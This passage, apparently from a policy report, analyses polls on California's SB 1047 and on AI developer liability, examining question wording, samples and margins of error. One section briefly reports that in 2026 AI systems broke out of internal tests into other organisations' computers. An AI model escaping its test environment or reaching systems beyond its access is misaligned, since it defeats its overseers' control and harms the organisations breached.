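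Almost all of the fall in agreement with the bill's side between the last two questions came from Democrats and independents. Agreement dropped 11 points among Democrats but rose one point among Republicans. Democrats may have been reacting to the news that Pelosi and Breed opposed the bill and Musk supported it, while the mention of Musk may have kept some Republicans on the bill's side. But the opponents' arguments also changed, which may have contributed to the fall. In the earlier question, opponents warned about concentrated power and argued that laws should address current harms, leaving long-term risks to the national government. In the later question, they warned that vague and burdensome rules would stifle innovation and hurt startups, which respondents may have found more persuasive.

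Another question tested the opponents' main argument from the opening question, that SB 1047 would entrench large companies. Asked what worried them more, 54% of respondents chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% chose the concentration of power in big technology companies and closed models.

### Why agreed wording is stronger evidence

When one side writes a poll, a reader has to guess how far the wording was chosen to produce the result. Joint authorship removes much of that doubt, because Ball had a reason to object to anything that would inflate support for the bill and Colson to anything that would depress it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", researchers' term for a study designed jointly by people on opposite sides of a dispute.

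Support was three points lower with the wording AIPI agreed on with Ball than with the question AIPI had written by itself in early August, a difference small enough to be chance. If AIPI's own wording had been adding much support, a critic's edits should have lowered the figure further. The comparison is not exact, because the legislature amended the bill between the two polls, but it makes it harder to dismiss the August result as a product of slanted wording.

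According to AIPI's release, Ball's part in the survey was developing the questions and their wording. AIPI collected the answers through web panels in English, adjusted them to match the population and wrote the release, which called the result a "decisive majority". Ball's involvement therefore does not show that the sample was representative, and a problem with AIPI's panels could have affected both this poll and AIPI's earlier ones.

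Ball was also only one critic and did not represent the Chamber. The opposing argument in the opening question reflected his kind of objection, about open-source AI and competition. Respondents had not yet read that companies might leave California or that developers would be responsible for misuse they could not control. The warning about startups and innovation came only in the question with names, where the bill's side had its smallest lead, 15 points. A poll the Chamber had helped write might have found less support than 62%, though the 48% suggests that supporters could still have outnumbered opponents.

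AIPI's release includes no comment from Ball on the result. In an essay written after the veto and quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he urged supporters of the bill to break it into smaller pieces and look for consensus, for example on audits or whistleblower protection. He warned them against joining unions and other critics of technology in a broader campaign against AI, though he wrote that this might well be "the path of least resistance" given "public sentiment about AI" and politicians' eagerness to regulate. Ball evidently thought the public was open to regulating AI, but he did not treat this as a reason to support SB 1047.

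### The 34-point gap

Support was 34 points higher in the Colson–Ball poll than in the Chamber's, and opposition was 21 points lower. The other 13 points come from respondents who took neither side, who made up 26% of the Chamber's sample and 13% of the Colson–Ball sample. These differences are far larger than sampling error would produce. They indicate that many voters had no settled opinion on SB 1047 and formed one from what the pollster told them.

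The other polls help narrow down which parts of the Chamber's question mattered. The mention of a new regulator probably did not drive most of the opposition, since Colson and Ball also mentioned a state board and found 62% support. The prospect of companies leaving probably does not explain the opposition by itself either. In July, respondents to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* read that argument, along with a warning that small developers would suffer most, and 59% supported the bill.

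Three features unique to the Chamber's poll could each have lowered support. Respondents read about fines on small startups as a fact rather than as an opponent's claim, heard no argument for the bill, and had just answered a question about millions of new jobs. These features could also have reinforced one another, because a warning about lost jobs is probably more persuasive when nobody has explained the law's purpose.

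The polls also differed in ways unrelated to the arguments. Bold Decision offered "neutral" as an answer, recruited its own respondents and asked about "a proposal like SB 1047" rather than the bill itself. By September, the legislature had softened the bill, and Anthropic had told Newsom that complying with it looked feasible, as IAPP reported. These changes could have affected some answers, though probably few voters followed them.

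Only a split-sample test could separate these influences, and neither Bold Decision's poll nor AIPI's polls included one. To measure the effect of the startup claim, for example, Bold Decision would have had to show half its respondents the words "small startup companies" and the other half "companies that spend more than $100 million training a model", with everything else the same.

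## What the polls asked about liability itself

Pollsters had only a few words to tell voters how SB 1047 would hold a company responsible, and their wording differed greatly. The table covers the 2024 polls whose sponsors published the question. The Chamber's wording comes from Rosenblatt's memo.

| Poll | What could happen to the company | What it would have done wrong | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
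| David Binder Research, May | It could be "held accountable" | Failed to test or to add safeguards | The Attorney General |
| AIPI, July | The law would "create liability" | Caused catastrophic harm without "appropriate precautions" | Not stated |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber, August | It might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" | State officials, by implication |
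| YouGov, September | As in May | As in May | The Attorney General |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | It could face "civil actions" | Committed "violations" of the bill | The Attorney General |

Only AIPI's own wording, in *SB 1047 Survey*, made harm a condition of legal responsibility. Under the other descriptions, a company would answer to the state for skipping a test, ignoring an order or breaking some other rule, whether or not its model had hurt anyone. In the wording that AIPI agreed on with Ball, catastrophic harm appeared only in the supporters' argument. People who said yes to these other questions were approving the enforcement of safety rules. Many of them may also have wanted developers to pay for catastrophes, but the pollsters did not ask them that.

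AIPI's July description does not isolate liability either, because it combined safety tests and liability in a single question. Respondents who wanted the tests but disliked lawsuits could give only one answer for both. AIPI also asked about liability separately, in July and again in early August.

### The July and August questions

In July, after an opening question on the bill, AIPI's poll listed eight elements of SB 1047 and asked respondents whether they supported each one. The liability element read: "Hold developers of large models liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models." Seventy percent of respondents supported it, 9% opposed it and 20% were not sure. The crosstabs (results broken down by group) on the Future of Life Institute's website show the same totals.

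Support was 80% among Democrats, 63% among Republicans and 60% among independents, and no group in the crosstabs fell below 60%. It was 73% among people who worked in technology and 70% among everyone else. Liability ranked fourth among the eight elements, just below general safety measures and an emergency shutdown, and well above the proposed regulator.

In early August, AIPI found 80% support for the liability provision. In its release, AIPI paraphrased the provision as one that would "establish liability for catastrophic harms potentially caused by AI" and did not report how many people opposed it. If AIPI reused the July wording, support rose ten points in less than four weeks.

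Californians probably had not warmed to liability in particular. Support for the other three provisions in the August release rose by almost the same amount: from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 83% for cybersecurity protections, and from 73% to 82% for the shutdown capability. Such a uniform rise probably came from a change in the sample or in how AIPI asked the questions. The two polls suggest that 70% to 80% of Californians on AIPI's panels would endorse catastrophe liability when asked about it in one sentence.

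### Why liability polled better than the bill

In both polls, more respondents supported liability than supported SB 1047, by 70% to 59% in July and 80% to 65% in August. At least 11% of the July sample and 15% of the August sample must therefore have supported liability but not the bill.

It is harder to tell how many of the bill's supporters wanted liability. Three in ten July respondents did not support the liability element, and in principle all of them could have supported the bill, so the share who supported both could have been anywhere from 29% to 59%. AIPI could have narrowed this range by comparing each respondent's two answers, but its crosstabs break the results down only by characteristics such as age, party and education.

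Part of the gap probably arose because AIPI included arguments against the bill in the opening question but not in the questions on single elements. Respondents had read those arguments a few minutes earlier, but when asked about liability, they weren't reminded that it might create red tape or drive companies away. The party results fit this explanation. Among Republicans, support was 19 points higher for liability than for the bill, and opposition fell from 33% to 12%. Among Democrats and independents, support was only nine points higher. The warnings had probably put off Republicans most, so leaving them out would raise Republican support most.

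The question on liability also mentioned no downsides, such as a penalty or the possibility that developers would release fewer models or charge more for them. The phrase "developers of large models" even countered one of the opponents' objections, that the bill would burden small developers most.

Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support, though. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Many respondents may not have seen a slowdown as a drawback. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Companies leaving California or a startup facing ruinous fines would be clearer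 drawbacks.

A third reason is that the bill contained many provisions. A voter who disliked any one of them could reject the whole bill, while the liability question covered only one. Single provisions do not always poll better than a whole bill, though. In July, three of the eight elements had no more support than the bill itself, mainly because around a third of respondents were unsure about them. In a Massachusetts poll of July 2026, 75% of voters supported a proposed AI safety law, but support for nine regulatory steps averaged 56%, according to GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. Liability for catastrophes is easy to understand and agree with, which probably raised its support more than being asked about separately did.

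AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, all asked of the same 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. The policies differed somewhat as well as the wording, so framing alone may not explain the 19-point range. Still, the gaps of 11 and 15 points in California look unremarkable by comparison.

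The July respondents were even more hesitant when AIPI asked what politicians should do. Only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for SB 1047, and 38% were unsure. Support for the liability element in the same sample was 70%, 23 points higher. Most respondents therefore agreed with the principle, but many of them stopped short of wanting their representatives to vote for this bill.

### Did voters endorse strict liability?

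AIPI's opening question applied liability only to developers that had not taken appropriate precautions. The separate question on liability did not include that condition. Read literally, it described strict liability for catastrophes, which is broader than anything in SB 1047.

The question was also less specific than the bill about what counts as causing harm. The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The original developer would not be liable if the criminal could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily. AIPI's phrase "caused by their models" does not specify whether such a case counts. Some respondents may have imagined a model acting on its own, and others people using one in an attack.

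The 70% result does not establish that this share of Californians wanted strict liability. AIPI presented the provision as part of SB 1047, and respondents had just read that the bill covered developers that failed to take precautions. Some presumably assumed that the provision had the same condition. Others may have assumed that a company whose model causes a catastrophe must have been careless, and so would not have considered whether a careful company should also be liable.

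No SB 1047 pollster reported a split-sample test in which only half of the respondents read that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The omission matters because it is still an open policy question whether liability should be strict or depend on a failure to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described that choice as a core dispute over harm by AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

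The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) came closest to asking about liability itself. Its national survey in February 2026 asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two statements. One was that people and companies that build AI "must be responsible for harms it causes", with clear safety standards, real oversight and stronger responsibility in high-stakes areas. The other was that accountability "should focus on real negligence and fraud", because sweeping liability would make developers afraid to release products. Respondents preferred the first statement by 72% to 15%, with 13% unsure.

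This result is better evidence that voters reject a package of narrow liability and light regulation than that they prefer strict liability. The second statement combined fault-based liability with light oversight and safe harbors, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. A respondent who believed that only careless companies should pay, but who also wanted strong oversight, would have had good reason to choose the first statement, because it did not say that careful companies should pay too.

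### Anthropic's amendments: before the harm or after it

AIPI's early-August poll also contained a question that is easy to mistake for a measure of support for liability. On 23 July 2024, Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposing changes to SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times reported that he wanted the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes, instead of on enforcement before any harm occurred.

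AIPI tested this proposal after giving respondents arguments on both sides. According to its release, 69% said the bill should enforce safety standards before any potential harm occurs, and 17% agreed that it should "only hold companies liable after catastrophic harm occurs". The remaining 14% chose neither.

Respondents chose between two designs for a law. Anthropic's design kept liability but gave up most enforcement before harm, while the July version of the bill had both, so choosing enforcement before harm did not mean rejecting liability afterwards. In the same poll, 80% of respondents supported liability for catastrophic harm, so at least 49% must have supported it and also chosen enforcement before harm. Quoting the 17% as support for catastrophe liability would understate that support by more than 60 points.

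The 69% figure also does not measure support for liability, because respondents who wanted inspectors and safety rules but no lawsuits would have given the same answer as those who wanted lawsuits as well. Respondents who opposed the whole bill had no suitable option, except possibly AIPI's "not sure" category.

The wording, as far as the release gives it, also favoured early enforcement, because the word "only" made the alternative sound like waiting for a disaster. This description leaves out the rationale for Anthropic's proposal, which is that a company that expects to pay heavily for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it and may know better than a state agency which precautions work. That argument is weaker where the damage could exceed what the company could pay, since the threat of liability stops growing once the company would be bankrupt. Respondents would have needed to hear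 some version of these arguments to judge the two designs on their merits.

AIPI's release added to the confusion over terms. Colson, the institute's director, listed "removing pre-harm liability" among the changes that voters rejected. Here, "liability" meant penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet hurt anyone. Readers who took the word in its ordinary sense could have concluded that Anthropic wanted to remove developers' liability, when it actually wanted to rely mainly on that liability.

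Ten days after the poll, the legislature moved partway towards Anthropic's design by limiting suits before any harm had occurred. Brookings called this limit the most significant of the August amendments. Injunctions remained available, although Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that such suits were no longer possible at all. The amended bill therefore fell between the two options in AIPI's question.

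A national question from June 2026 produced a similar split. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 68% preferred a formal safety review before the release of the most advanced models, and 20% preferred to rely mostly on companies' own tests, with the government stepping in "mainly after problems occur". The question compared the review to the one for new drugs, which probably made it more attractive. The result suggests the preference for acting early was not limited to California or the summer of 2024. But AIPI did not say whether stepping in would involve liability, so the result is not evidence of people's views on liability.

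### National and state questions since 2023

Few pollsters outside California have asked specifically about liability for catastrophes. AIPI came close in two national polls, one reported in its *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* and the other in a February 2024 release. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground* reported a related poll in Illinois, and YouGov polled the British public in August 2026. The table gives the wording from the published reports.

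| Poll | What respondents judged | For liability | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI and YouGov, US voters, September 2023 | Liability for "harms from technology they create" | 73% | 11% |
| AIPI, US voters, February 2024 | Liability of a model's maker if someone uses the model to help create a virus | 67% | 13% |
| Impact Research, Illinois, February 2026 | Laws that exempt AI companies from legal liability | About 90% against exemption | Not reported |
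| YouGov, Britain, August 2026 | Legal liability for damage caused by companies' AI systems | 64% | Not reported |

The 2023 question did not specify how large the harm would be. Respondents in the 73% could have been thinking of anything from a faulty medical answer to an engineered epidemic. The result shows that holding AI companies liable was popular before SB 1047 existed, but it does not measure support for making them liable for catastrophes in particular.

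The virus question is more informative because it involved a large-scale danger and a human wrongdoer. It comes closer than any SB 1047 poll with published wording to testing the Chamber of Commerce's objection about misuse by others. In the February 2024 poll, two-thirds of respondents would have held the company liable even though someone else had set out to make the virus.

AIPI's release describes the 13% in one place as people who would hold only the individual liable, and in another as people who would not hold the company liable. The difference affects what the 67% agreed to. If the alternative was to blame only the individual, respondents could choose company liability without excusing the criminal. AIPI also told respondents about OpenAI's research on whether its models increased the risk of bioterrorism, and 62% said the results made them more concerned. If that information came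 before the liability question, it may have raised support for company liability. As in California, the reported wording did not mention whether the company had taken precautions.

More of the same respondents supported prevention than liability, with 79% wanting companies to test models before release to make sure nobody could use them to create viruses. This fits the preference for early action in AIPI's later polls, and here AIPI measured support for each policy separately instead of making people choose between them.

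### Exemptions in Illinois

The Illinois poll asked instead about exemptions from liability. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI commissioned it, and the Secure AI Project was supporting a stricter AI bill in the state. Transformer's account appears to cover only Democrats and independents, so "nine in ten" should not be read as a figure for all Illinois voters.

SB 3444, a bill introduced in the Illinois Senate that February, was an obvious subject for such a question. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would protect a developer that published these documents but was careless.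 SB 1047, by contrast, would have made carelessness the basis of liability.

"Exempt" describes SB 3444 only loosely, because the bill would have left some liability in place and attached conditions to the protection. Some voters who oppose a blanket exemption might accept a limited one for companies that publish their safety plans. Others might be angrier about the bill once they learned that publishing two documents could shield a careless company after a mass-casualty attack. A poll for legislators weighing SB 3444 would have had to state these conditions, and Transformer's report does not indicate that this one did.

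In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the two companies were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe. By May, OpenAI appeared to be retreating from its support for the liability shield, according to a Transformer report quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*.

AIPI's June 2026 poll included an option that resembles a complete exemption: users would bear "all responsibility for illegal activity," and the makers of AI models would face no additional regulation. Only 8% chose this over mandatory safety measures, which 78% preferred, but 17% chose it when the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems. Two questions about local data centers included an option with the same division of responsibility. It drew 6% when the alternative was data centers with safety rules and 21%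 when the alternative was a ban on new ones. Support thus depended heavily on the alternative offered, and each option combined responsibility with regulation. The results suggest that few voters like leaving all responsibility to users, but AIPI did not directly ask whether developers should be liable in any of the poll's 35 questions.

### After the hacking incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken out of internal tests and into other organisations' computers. After these reports, YouGov asked people in Britain who bore the most responsibility for such incidents, and 56% named the company that had built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, and 7% the company whose systems were breached.

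YouGov then asked which rules should be in place. Legal liability for damage was the most popular answer at 64%, ahead of stricter government regulation of testing (61%), independent audits (42%) and industry self-regulation (24%). Respondents could evidently choose several measures, since the percentages add up to far more than 100. The 36% who did not choose liability may have opposed it or simply preferred other items on the list. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that Britons favour liability less than Californians, who answered yes or no to a single proposal.

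These incidents made AI hacking more concrete for respondents than any description of SB 1047 could have in 2024. But YouGov asked about damage of any size, and a break-in during a test is far less serious than $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls of September 2026 found strong concern about serious harm and support for safety standards, but support for rules to prevent harm does not show who respondents think should pay for it.

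The Massachusetts poll of July 2026, which Anthropic sponsored, should be read with the same care. One of the nine regulatory steps in the poll was a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company would owe this penalty for breaking a rule, such as failing to update its safety plan once a year, even if nobody was harmed. After a catastrophe, a company that had followed every rule would owe nothing, and one that had broken a rule might owe $1 million for an attack that cost its victims hundreds of millions. Support for the penalty is therefore more like support for the fines in the Chamber's question than like the 70% support for holding developers liable for catastrophic harms.

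## Who was asked, how they could answer, and what the margins allow

Each pollster estimated the views of millions of people from the answers of roughly a thousand. The margin of error covers only how far chance could have distorted that estimate. It doesn't include error caused by differences between the people who took part and those who did not.

### How the samples were made

David Binder Research began with the voter file, the state's list of registered voters and the elections they voted in, so it could reach some people who would never join a survey panel. But most people ignore calls and texts from pollsters, and the firm's summary doesn't give a response rate, so readers cannot tell how self-selected the 800 respondents were.

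AIPI used web panels, so Californians who had never signed up for one could not take part. YouGov also recruits volunteers, then selects respondents from its panel to match a target population, here registered voters nationwide. Bold Decision interviewed likely voters online, but Rosenblatt did not report whether the firm found them through a panel or the voter file.

The polls may also have differed in whom they represented. AIPI's topline, *SB 1047 Survey*, refers to the July sample as "California respondents", but AIPI described the same 1,000 people to the press as "California voters". AIPI may have screened out non-voters without mentioning it in the topline. If it did not, the July sample included some adults who do not vote, and the August sample of "California voters" came from a narrower population.

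AIPI interviewed only in English, while David Binder Research also interviewed in Spanish. Adding Spanish speakers would probably have changed AIPI's results little, because Latino respondents were about as favourable as respondents overall, both in AIPI's July poll (60% compared with 59%) and in the May poll once respondents had heard more about the bill (83% versus 82%).

### What weighting can and cannot correct

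If college graduates make up 40% of a state's voters but 60% of a sample, the pollster can restore the right proportions by counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. In AIPI's July poll, 63% of graduates and 56% of other respondents supported SB 1047. At those rates, support in this sample would be 60% before weighting and 59% after. Weighting changes a result much only if groups disagree sharply and their proportions in the sample are far off.

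AIPI did not weight its results by age, though YouGov adjusted for it. The omission probably made little difference on the main question, because support in July was 60% among people under 45, 56% among those aged 45 to 64 and 59% among older people.

Weighting cannot correct for differences that the pollster has not measured. Suppose two women have the same race and education and voted the same way in 2020, but one takes online surveys every week and the other never does. A pollster who counts the first woman more heavily to stand in for the second assumes that they think alike about AI. They may not, since regular survey-takers spend more time online and have probably used AI more. That could make them more favorable towards it or more alert to its dangers, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. In the toplines that Economic Security Project Action published, YouGov warned that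 its margin of error does not reflect selection bias in who joins a panel or answers a particular survey.

### Working out the margins

The usual margin of error for a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true population figure. Weighting widens the margin because it counts some people more than others, which makes the result depend on fewer of them.

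AIPI reported a margin of error of 5.2 points for its July poll of 1,000 people, which is 1.68 times the 3.1 points expected from a simple random sample of that size. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 355 people (1,000 divided by 1.68 squared). The table repeats this calculation for the other polls that reported a margin.

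| Poll | People | Margin for a random sample of that size | Margin reported | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No allowance for weighting |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 355 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 400 |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber (Rosenblatt), August | 1,005 | 3.09 | 3.09 | No allowance for weighting |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
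| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 780 |
| USC and partners, September | 1,685 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No allowance for weighting |

The Chamber's margin of error is not directly comparable with AIPI's much larger one, because the two measure different things. Rosenblatt gave the standard margin for a random sample of 1,005 people and described no weighting. If Bold Decision weighted its answers, the true margin was wider than 3.09 points. If it did not, any imbalance in who responded remained in the results.

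The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research institute, surveyed 1,071 likely voters in late August and early September 2024 through Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which recruits members from randomly chosen home addresses. PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) reports a margin of 3.7 points after accounting for weighting, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample of that size. The same adjustment would widen the Chamber's margin to about 3.8 points.

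YouGov's allowance for weighting is small because its weights varied little, with most respondents counting for close to one person each. AIPI's July and August samples evidently needed heavier weighting. Another AIPI survey, of 1,053 people, used the same weighting variables and had a margin of 4.9 points, so the September figure of 3.5 looks like the exception. The September sample may have resembled the electorate more closely before weighting, or AIPI may have calculated the margin differently.

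All of these margins somewhat understate the uncertainty in web panel polls. The formula assumes that the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, but pollsters don't know this for volunteers.

Even so, chance cannot explain which side led in any of the main polls, or the gap between AIPI's July result and the Chamber's. Supporters led by 39 points in AIPI's July poll, with a margin of error of about 8 points on that lead. Opponents led by 18 points in the Chamber's poll, with a margin of about 5 points, or 9 if its effective sample size was no larger than that of AIPI's July poll.

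Figures for each party are much less reliable. If a quarter of AIPI's July respondents were Republicans, their effective sample size was about 90, and any figure for them had a margin of error of around 10 points. Support among Republicans was 13 points higher in early August than in July, but the margin of error on that change would be about 14 points, so the rise could be chance. The July lead among Republicans, 44% to 33%, could also be chance.

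### Did support rise during the summer?

AIPI's three summer polls found 59%, 65% and then 70% support for SB 1047. Whether support really rose depends on the margin of error for the difference between two polls, which is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For July and early August, that is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points. The table applies the same calculation to the later polls, taking 4.2 points as the margin for late August.

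| Comparison | Change in support | Margin on the change | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to early August | +6 | 7.1 | No |
| Early August to late August | +5 | 6.5 | No |
| July to late August | +11 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Late August to the poll with Ball | −8 | 5.5 | Yes |

Neither of the two increases between consecutive polls exceeds its margin of error, but the full 11-point rise from July to late August does. Picking the largest of three differences makes a false positive more likely. A standard correction for this raises the threshold to about 8 points, which the full rise still exceeds.

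The test assumes that AIPI asked the same question of the same kind of sample. The opening sentence of the question, on safety tests and liability, was the same in both polls, and the arguments probably were too. It is less clear that the samples were comparable, because the July topline did not describe its respondents as voters. A different mix of respondents could have produced a different result even if nobody had changed their mind.

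The early August answers suggest that something like this happened. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so support's lead barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The share of respondents who took neither side fell from 22% to about 10%, well beyond the margin of error of roughly 5 points for that change. Californians may have made up their minds in those four weeks, since the bill was in the news. But support for single provisions also rose by nine or ten points, and a panel sample with more people willing to give a firm answer would produce both changes.

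The table also casts doubt on a steady climb in support. If the rise to 70% was a real change in opinion, the fall to 62% two or three weeks later needs explaining. The obvious explanation is the new wording that Colson and Ball agreed on, which means a change of wording can shift support by about as much as the whole summer's supposed trend.

### "Not sure", "neutral" and no third answer

YouGov's respondents favoured signing the bill by 80% to 20%. In AIPI's July poll, 52% thought Newsom should sign it, 14% thought he should veto it, and 34% were unsure. The most visible difference between the polls is that YouGov offered only "sign it" and "reject it". YouGov also surveyed national voters, while AIPI surveyed Californians, and the polls differed in their dates and in what respondents had read about the bill.

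Leaving out AIPI's unsure respondents makes its result 79% to 21%, almost identical to YouGov's, but YouGov's own figures suggest that unsure people would not have divided in the same way as everyone else. YouGov first asked respondents whether they supported the bill, and 78% supported it, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. It then asked the same people about signing the bill, without a "not sure" option, and the favourable side gained two points while the unfavourable side gained eight. If nobody who had already taken a side switched, the unsure respondents split four to one against signing.

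Only about 114 people were in that unsure group, so the ratio is rough. If AIPI's unsure third had split the same way, the July result would have been 59% to 41% for signing, which is still a majority but well below 80%.

AIPI's July poll also included a question, with no "not sure" option, on how aggressively SB 1047 would regulate AI. Of those polled, 14% answered "too aggressive", 60% "just right" and 25% "not aggressive enough". Although 85% chose one of the last two answers, only 52% of the same people wanted Newsom to sign the bill, so at least 33% of the sample called it just right or too weak without wanting it signed. "Just right" is an easy answer for someone with no opinion, so it would be unwise to count all 60% as satisfied with the bill.

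Bold Decision offered "neutral" as its middle answer. A person can be neutral after weighing the arguments, whereas "not sure" suits someone who has not reached a view. When the Chamber's poll offered both options in a question about AI in general, many more respondents chose "neutral" (37%) than "don't know / not sure" (4%). The SB 1047 question offered "neutral" but no "not sure" option, so the 26% who chose "neutral" must include some people who did not know.

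Missing options also make it harder to tell who voters thought should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level and 25% said the state level, but respondents could not choose both. In the poll by Colson and Ball a month later, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% still wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. A voter who preferred a national law but would accept a state one in the meantime could have chosen the more popular answer in both polls.

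### Surveys without a stake in the bill

The September survey by USC and its partner universities is one known poll from outside the campaign that measured support for SB 1047 itself. About 57% of respondents supported the bill and 15% opposed it. In *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now*, Korte and Gardiner (2024) described the rest as undecided.

For an earlier wave of the same series, Grose, Mendez Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *California Elections and Policy Poll*, drew names at random from the voter file and kept people who described themselves as extremely or somewhat likely to vote. They interviewed in English and Spanish, recruited extra Asian American, Black and Latino voters, and weighted the results to match the electorate. If the September poll used the same method, its sample probably represents likely voters better than any web panel does. Its stated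 margin of 2.4 points doesn't account for the weighting. Applying PPIC's allowance for weighting would widen the margin to about 3 points, and support would still be above 50%.

The survey by Colson and Ball, from the same fortnight, found both more support (62%) and more opposition (25%) than the USC poll, mainly because fewer people were undecided. Among respondents who took a side, 79% supported the bill in the USC poll and 71% in the Colson and Ball survey. An independent team using a different kind of sample found at least as favourable a balance of opinion as AIPI did, which is the best available evidence that AIPI's majority was not produced by its choice of panels. The comparison is not conclusive because USC's question wording is unpublished.

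Likely voters in the USC poll were about as ready to give an opinion on SB 1047 as on measures they would vote on a few weeks later. About 23% had no position on Proposition 36, a crime measure on the November ballot, and nearly a third had none on Proposition 33, on rent control.

Other independent surveys bear on the bill less directly. The Berkeley IGS Poll, which emails random samples of registered voters, ran from 31 July to 11 August 2024, overlapping with both AIPI's August poll and the Chamber's. However, *Tabulations from an Early August 2024 Poll of California Likely Voters* (DiCamillo, 2024) covers ballot propositions. Carnegie California (2025) commissioned YouGov to survey 1,601 adults in English and Spanish in June and July 2025, after inviting comments on the survey from state officials, industry and civil society. The bill had been vetoed nine months earlier, so the results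 can show what Californians think about AI, but not how they would have judged SB 1047. Quinnipiac's finding in September 2026 that 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards also suggests that the public favours regulation, but the poll was national and followed that summer's hacking incidents.

It is also unknown how many Californians had heard of the bill before a pollster described it to them. In the Chamber's poll, 87% had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but Bold Decision published no question about awareness of SB 1047, and neither did AIPI in July or YouGov in September. The closest substitute is AIPI's July question on signing or vetoing the bill. A third of respondents had no answer to it, even after reading the arguments for and against the bill twice and considering eight of its provisions one by one.

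## Liability for catastrophes compared with liability for everyday harms

In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 70% of Californians supported liability for catastrophic harm from AI. They might also have supported liability for everyday harms, such as a phone scam carried out with AI. If so, their answers reflected a general belief that AI companies should pay for harm they contribute to, and depended little on the scale of the disasters in SB 1047.

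A pollster could compare views on the two kinds of liability by randomly splitting one sample and changing only the harm. Half the respondents might read that a criminal used an AI model to steal $50,000 from a retired couple, and the other half that a criminal used the same model to shut down a power grid and cause $600 million in damage. Everyone would get the same information about the developer, including whether it had taken reasonable precautions, and choose from the same answers. No known survey or experiment has this design, so the comparison depends on studies that also changed other things.

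### Sharing the blame with users and other companies

The answers a poll offers can greatly change its results. In February 2024, the consumer website All About Cookies asked 1,000 American adults which one party should bear primary responsibility for illegal AI-generated content (*Most Internet Users Have Been Fooled by AI-Generated Content Online*). Users were chosen by 72%, the sites that host the content by 16%, and the makers of the AI tool by 12%. That same month, AIPI found that 84% of voters thought companies should be liable if people used their models to make fake political content. The samples and the content differed, but most of the gap between 12% and 84% probably arose because All About Cookies allowed only one answer.

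Many people want both the user and the company to be liable. When AIPI asked about each in January 2024, 91% of voters said individuals who use AI to make deepfake pornography should be liable, and 87% said the companies that create the models should be, so at least 78% must have said both. Ranking questions also show some of this shared responsibility. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), only 12% of Americans ranked the platform that carried harmful AI-generated political content as the most responsible of four parties, but another 32% ranked it second.

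Answers also depend on which company the pollster names. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives customers inaccurate information, and 54% chose the company using the chatbot while 26% chose its developer. People may also blame the developer less when a professional is involved between the AI and the victim. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66% of the American public thought physicians should be responsible for errors in care delivered with medical AI, and 33% thought vendors should be. AIPI's question on catastrophe liability mentioned only developers, so the only other party respondents could blame was a criminal they might imagine.

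*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reported that participants in its experiments blamed both developers and users heavily in every scenario. It suggested that the law start from joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the parties at fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in everyday cases: a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Each participant judged two cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

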